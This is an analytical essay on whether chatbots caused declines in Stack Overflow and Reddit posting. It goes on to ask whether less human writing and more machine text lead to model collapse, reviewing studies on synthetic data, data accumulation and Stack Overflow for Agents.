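Among 223,775 comments, the two detectors found no extra machine writing in informational communities, but neither could reliably recognise comments from two of the four chatbots. With three of the four chatbots as the benchmark, the margin of error exceeds 5.1 points. A smaller hidden decline is therefore possible, but one as large as Stack Overflow's is very unlikely.

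Over a longer period, posting in Reddit's informational communities increased relative to hobby groups, and was 24% higher on that measure in 2024–25 than in 2021–22. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and introduced AI summaries in its search results that May. Either could have changed how many people reached Reddit, so Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute the increase to ChatGPT.

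### Does the criticism apply to Stack Overflow?

Ibrahim and Zaki write that no earlier study had compared affected communities with ones that AI could not easily replace, over the same months. That is unfair to del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors, who followed all their comparison sites over the same weeks as Stack Overflow and chose the two mathematics forums because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. But their comparison sites were separate websites, so Ibrahim and Zaki are right that the estimate includes the effect of anything that happened only on Stack Overflow, such as the suspensions and the longer waits for new users.

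The placebo dates give fair reason to question the 25% figure, but they don't settle whether it is right. The drifts that matched the largest published effects came from curiosity communities and from comparisons between types of community. In the comparison of informational with hobby groups, no placebo date showed a fall of more than about 12%, so a 25% fall there would have stood out. Reddit data cannot show how far Stack Overflow tends to drift from its four comparison sites in six months.

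Del Rio-Chanona's team checked for drift during 2022, and in the preprint they allowed each site its own trend from 2019. Repeating the analysis with pretend ChatGPT launch dates in 2019 or 2021 would be a harder test. The data and code are public, so anyone could extend the series and run that test.

The Reddit result is also weak evidence about programmers. Only three of the 26 informational communities are about programming, and each has no more weight in the result than the forums on car repair or student loans. Ibrahim and Zaki attribute the contrast with Stack Overflow to differences between the platforms.

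Subject matter can explain only part of the difference. ChatGPT was good at common programming tasks from the start, and a programmer can run the code and see at once whether it works. Someone with a legal or medical problem has no such test and may want to hear from a person who has been through it. However, Burtch, Lee and Chen found no decline in Reddit's developer communities either. Their comparison with the previous year could have missed a loss if those communities were otherwise growing, but it showed nothing like Stack Overflow's fall.

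The remaining explanation is how people are treated on each site. Stack Overflow requires a precise question that nobody has asked before, and other users may close one that falls short. Chatbots and Reddit users will answer vague or repeated questions, and Reddit also offers conversation that a chatbot can't fully replace. If this explanation is right, chatbots did the most damage where asking in public was already unpleasant and people came only for answers. Some programmers who gave up on Stack Overflow may also have moved to Reddit, which would widen the gap between the two results.

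Kim and colleagues cite research showing that views and edits fell more for Wikipedia articles that overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's responses than for other articles. As with programming languages on Stack Overflow, the losses were larger where ChatGPT was more useful.

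## Whether less public writing makes for worse models

Coding models improved greatly through 2026, while new questions on Stack Overflow fell to about 1,000 a month. In June, Stack Overflow (2026) described programmers as moving from writing code to directing AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. The fourth link in del Rio-Chanona's argument, that later models will be worse because they have less new human writing to learn from, combines two worries about training data. The progress of coding models seems to contradict this link, but it bears on each worry differently.

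### Too little human text, too much machine text

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that developers may run out of useful new text, and that text from models is unlikely to make up for the shortage. Models would become out of date without enough new human text, and training them on too much machine-written text could cause model collapse.

A shortage of new information and model collapse can each happen without the other. If programmers stopped posting and nobody published machine text, the next model would train on the same archive as the last one. It would handle old tools just as well but learn nothing about new ones. If programmers posted as much as ever while machine text flooded the web, fresh information would still be available, but model developers who couldn't filter out the machine text would risk collapse.

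When people ask a chatbot in private instead of posting online, they add nothing to the public web, so the switch directly causes only a shortage of new public writing. It also indirectly raises the risk of model collapse, because machine-generated text then makes up a larger share of what people still publish.

Less posting on Stack Overflow only slightly reduces the volume of text available for training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and they cite an estimate of about 1,000 trillion tokens for all available text. If the average post is 500 tokens long, Stack Overflow's whole archive of 58 million posts equals about 0.2% of Llama 3's training data, and a year of posting at the 2022 rate would add about 0.01%. Losing such posts matters only if they contain information that other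 text lacks, such as why a new release of a library (a package of ready-made code) breaks programs that used to work.

### How model collapse works

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. They identified three sources of error. A finite sample can miss rare events. A model may be too simple for its data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. The training procedure can also add errors. The next model learns these errors along with the real patterns, then adds more. Early on, models lose the rare cases. Later, their output varies much less and bears little resemblance to the original data.

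Finite samples are enough to cause collapse, as a small example shows:

1. Draw 100 samples from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. These stand for human writing.
2. Fit a normal distribution to them by calculating their mean and variance.
3. Draw 100 new samples from the fitted distribution and throw the old ones away.
4. Fit a distribution to the new samples, and repeat.

Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too small. The next round starts from this smaller variance and loses another 1% on average. After *k* rounds the expected variance is 0.99ᵏ times the original, or about 90% after 10 rounds and 37% after 100.

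This calculation divides the sum of squared deviations by 100. Shumailov and colleagues divide by 99, a standard correction that keeps the average variance over many runs at 1. The variance still shrinks in most runs, typically by about 1% a round, but a few runs with growing variance offset them in the average. The team proved that the variance of a run eventually falls to zero with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for looking at single runs because nobody can afford to train a large language model many times and average the results.

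*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that word variety shrinks in the same way. With 100 samples per training round, the expected chance that two randomly drawn words differ also falls by 1% each round.

Shumailov and colleagues then tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They scored the models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

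When the team mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each time, performance declined only slightly. The team also trained those models for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the result suggests that developers can prevent much of the damage by keeping a modest amount of human text.

Collapse is also slow when samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that for a normal distribution, the number of training rounds before collapse grows roughly in line with the number of samples. How long a word survives depends on how often it occurs. By their formula, a word that appears 1,000 times in the original text has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, while a word that appears ten times has at least that chance of surviving ten rounds. If this carries over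 to real models, obscure programming tools would disappear from their output long before popular ones.

### Adding machine text instead of replacing human text

In these examples, each round of machine text replaces all the earlier data. Developers normally keep their old data, and in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when they do.

They worked out the answer for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model, trained on real data, has error *C*. If each round's synthetic data replaces the previous data, the error after *n* rounds is *C* × *n*. If it is added to the earlier data instead, the error is *C* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds *C* × π²/6, or about 1.64 times the original error.

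| Rounds | Error if data is replaced | Error if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The error levels off because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data, so its noise shifts the model only a tenth as much as the first batch's did. The error grows with the square of that shift, so the tenth batch adds only a hundredth as much error as the first.

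Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained on simple children's stories. Models got worse with each generation when new model-written stories replaced the earlier ones, but their error stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the earlier ones. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the original stories, so the experiment tests the effect of accumulating data rather than the value of human writing.

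A bounded error can still be larger than the error from training on real data alone, and in the regression it ends up 64% higher. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than training only on real data. Rare details can also disappear. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data preserved the main differences between people, but the models seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories.

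The more important limit for del Rio-Chanona's argument is that the regression assumes the true relationship in the data stays the same in every round, so old data never goes out of date. Programming tools do change. Keeping Stack Overflow's archive preserves a model's knowledge of the tools people discussed there, but the archive contains nothing about a library released last month.

### The dispute over what counts as collapse

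Researchers still disagree about how serious collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under some, any rise in error is collapse, while under others error must grow without limit. Others are based on lost variety, lost rare cases, invented content, or a change in how much a model gains from additional data. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

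Different definitions also explain much of the apparent conflict with work on "strong" model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), that work proves that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. An error that has stopped falling is still bounded, so both results can be true.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic loss of performance, because developers add synthetic data to growing collections of human text. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but say it is unclear how many or how quickly. Two of the four authors, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not fully independent. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more worried about losing rare cases, and argue that the losses fall hardest on marginalised communities and those with little data.

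Other recent work is less reassuring than that of Schaeffer and colleagues. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) still call collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and write that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that models may need fresh human data in every round of training to stay robust over the long term. If so, an archive of old writing would not be enough, and the shortage of new writing would make collapse harder to prevent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard remedy as keeping real human text in the training data.

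In the largest experiment among these studies, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and found that the effect of synthetic text depends heavily on its type. Given enough data, models trained on two-thirds ordinary web text and one-third web text rephrased by a model reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Rephrased text on its own gave no such gain. Textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch did notably worse on their own, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict.

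Rephrasing may work better because it keeps information that people wrote down. The study covers only one round of training, and its tests left out code and mathematics. It is good evidence that synthetic text does not always ruin a model, but weaker evidence about programming.

It is hard to tell how much of the text that developers encounter is machine-written. *Future of AI Models* (2025) cites a finding that 74% of new web pages contained AI-generated material. That figure would include a mostly human page with one machine-written paragraph, so the share of text that is machine-written could be much lower.

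### How coding models can improve without new forum posts

Code has an advantage over most writing because a computer can check it. A developer can have a model write several solutions to a problem, run each against a set of tests, and train the next model on those that pass. The test results add information that the first model did not have, so this differs from training on a model's unchecked output. The worst errors don't accumulate unnoticed, though a program can pass the tests and still be insecure or badly designed.

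*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) applies a similar principle to training models to follow instructions. In each round, the method generates a large pool of instructions, selects some, and gets the answers from a strong, verified source. It then retrains the same base model on all the verified data collected so far.

Synthetic data can also get more out of a small amount of human writing. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text, almost all of it based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. On multiple-choice tests, one with about 600 million parameters came within five percentage points of Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on far more text. On open-ended tasks, it came within one point.

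The models did worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. Their training set was wholly synthetic, but it still depended on volunteers' writing. The team also added 130 documents to its sources, partly to cover recent events and AI research newer than its copy of Wikipedia.

Documentation is another substitute for forum posts. The makers of a library usually publish instructions, source code and notes on each new version, even if nobody discusses the library on a forum. Developers can train a model on these, or an agent can read them while it works. An agent can also install the library and experiment with it.

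Logs of chatbot conversations come closest to what Stack Overflow supplied. A programmer pastes in an error message, the chatbot suggests a fix, and the programmer often replies whether it worked. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues accept that such data, unlike synthetic data, can improve models significantly. They object that only the company that owns the model has it.

Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed to the progress of coding models because, as *It's All Training* points out, the leading labs don't publish their synthetic datasets. The progress does show that models can get much better at programming without a steady supply of new Stack Overflow posts, though they may still rely heavily on the old ones.

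### Tools too new for public discussion

The argument is strongest for libraries and tools that appeared after people began posting less. Documentation explains how a library should behave, but forum threads often recorded bugs and conflicts with other software that its makers had not foreseen. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues anticipated this problem for new programming languages.

In its June 2026 announcement, Stack Overflow describes the same weakness in coding agents, saying they can rely on obsolete libraries and outdated syntax because their training data is "frozen in time". In its example, an agent in San Francisco spends 20 minutes working around a software change, although an agent in London solved the same problem five minutes earlier. The solution is lost when the session ends.

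This example comes from a company selling a remedy, and the announcement gives no figures for how often the problem occurs. A better test would give agents tasks with libraries released after their training data ends, then compare their success with and without documentation, web search and other users' solutions. If documentation and experiment were enough, agents would mainly need more time and computing power to make up for the lack of public discussion. If they still failed on problems that other users had already solved, the loss of public answers would be making them less capable.

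Stack Overflow is also not the only public record. For instance, users report bugs on projects' GitHub pages, which agents can read. That reduces the gap, though a bug report doesn't always include a solution.

### Stack Overflow for Agents

The company's remedy is Stack Overflow for Agents, a shared store of solutions launched in beta on 10 June 2026. An agent searches the store before tackling a problem. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post for its human user to review. Other agents and developers then report whether the solution worked for them and under what conditions. Contributors earn reputation for checking solutions, not for posting them. Another company, Mozilla.ai, proposes a similar store called *cq*.

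If it works, the service would make solutions found in private available to others, restoring part of what substitution took away. Stack Overflow also promotes it to AI labs as a source of real failures and fixes, which it calls the hardest data to generate synthetically. Machines would write much of the text, but the reports of what worked would come from real use, so the data would be closer to tested code than to the unchecked text in the collapse experiments.

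The service depends on those checks actually happening. InfoQ (2026) reports that agents cannot publish without human review and approval, and that every contribution is tied to a person's account. Stack Overflow itself describes a looser arrangement, in which a file of instructions tells the agent to show its draft to the user. A user who approves drafts without reading them would add little protection.

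The company will also need volunteers' goodwill, and early signs were poor. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, a post on a personal blog, reports that the announcement had a score of −48 on the site's discussion forum. Even if the store succeeded, one company would control it, and that company also sells a private version to businesses that don't want to share their knowledge.

### Private logs and competition

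Finally, del Rio-Chanona argues that OpenAI would gain an advantage over its rivals. More users would give it more data, which would improve its model and attract still more users, until rivals could no longer catch up.

Shumailov and colleagues describe a different head start, in which companies that copied the web before machine-generated text became common have a cleaner record of human writing than later entrants can collect. This advantage is small for programming questions, because anyone could download Stack Overflow's pre-ChatGPT archive.

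Licensing deals could also favour large companies, since smaller developers may be unable to pay for similar access. OpenAI made agreements with Stack Overflow and Reddit in 2024, and Neowin's *Stack Overflow is launching a version of itself for AI agents* reports that Google has one with Stack Overflow too. But licensing people's writing doesn't give them a reason to write more. Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI may even have discouraged writing, since some users deleted their old answers in protest and Stack Overflow suspended their accounts.

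The prediction that the first company would extend its lead has held up poorly so far. OpenAI had an early lead in users, but others matched the original ChatGPT within about 18 months, in some cases with open models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further without access to its maker's logs.

Rivals can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a leading model has learned from private logs how to fix a common error, a competitor can ask it about that error and train its own model on the reply. The competitor then gets some of the value of the logs without seeing them. *It's All Training* also used a leading model's output to train the smaller models that generated its dataset.

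*Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that small models trained by distillation often fail on rare knowledge. A competitor distilling a model also has to know what to ask it. A company can see in its logs which problems its users are having this week, including bugs that nobody has described in public. Private data is hardest to replace for these problems, so the companies with the most users have an advantage with the new tools that have the least public discussion.
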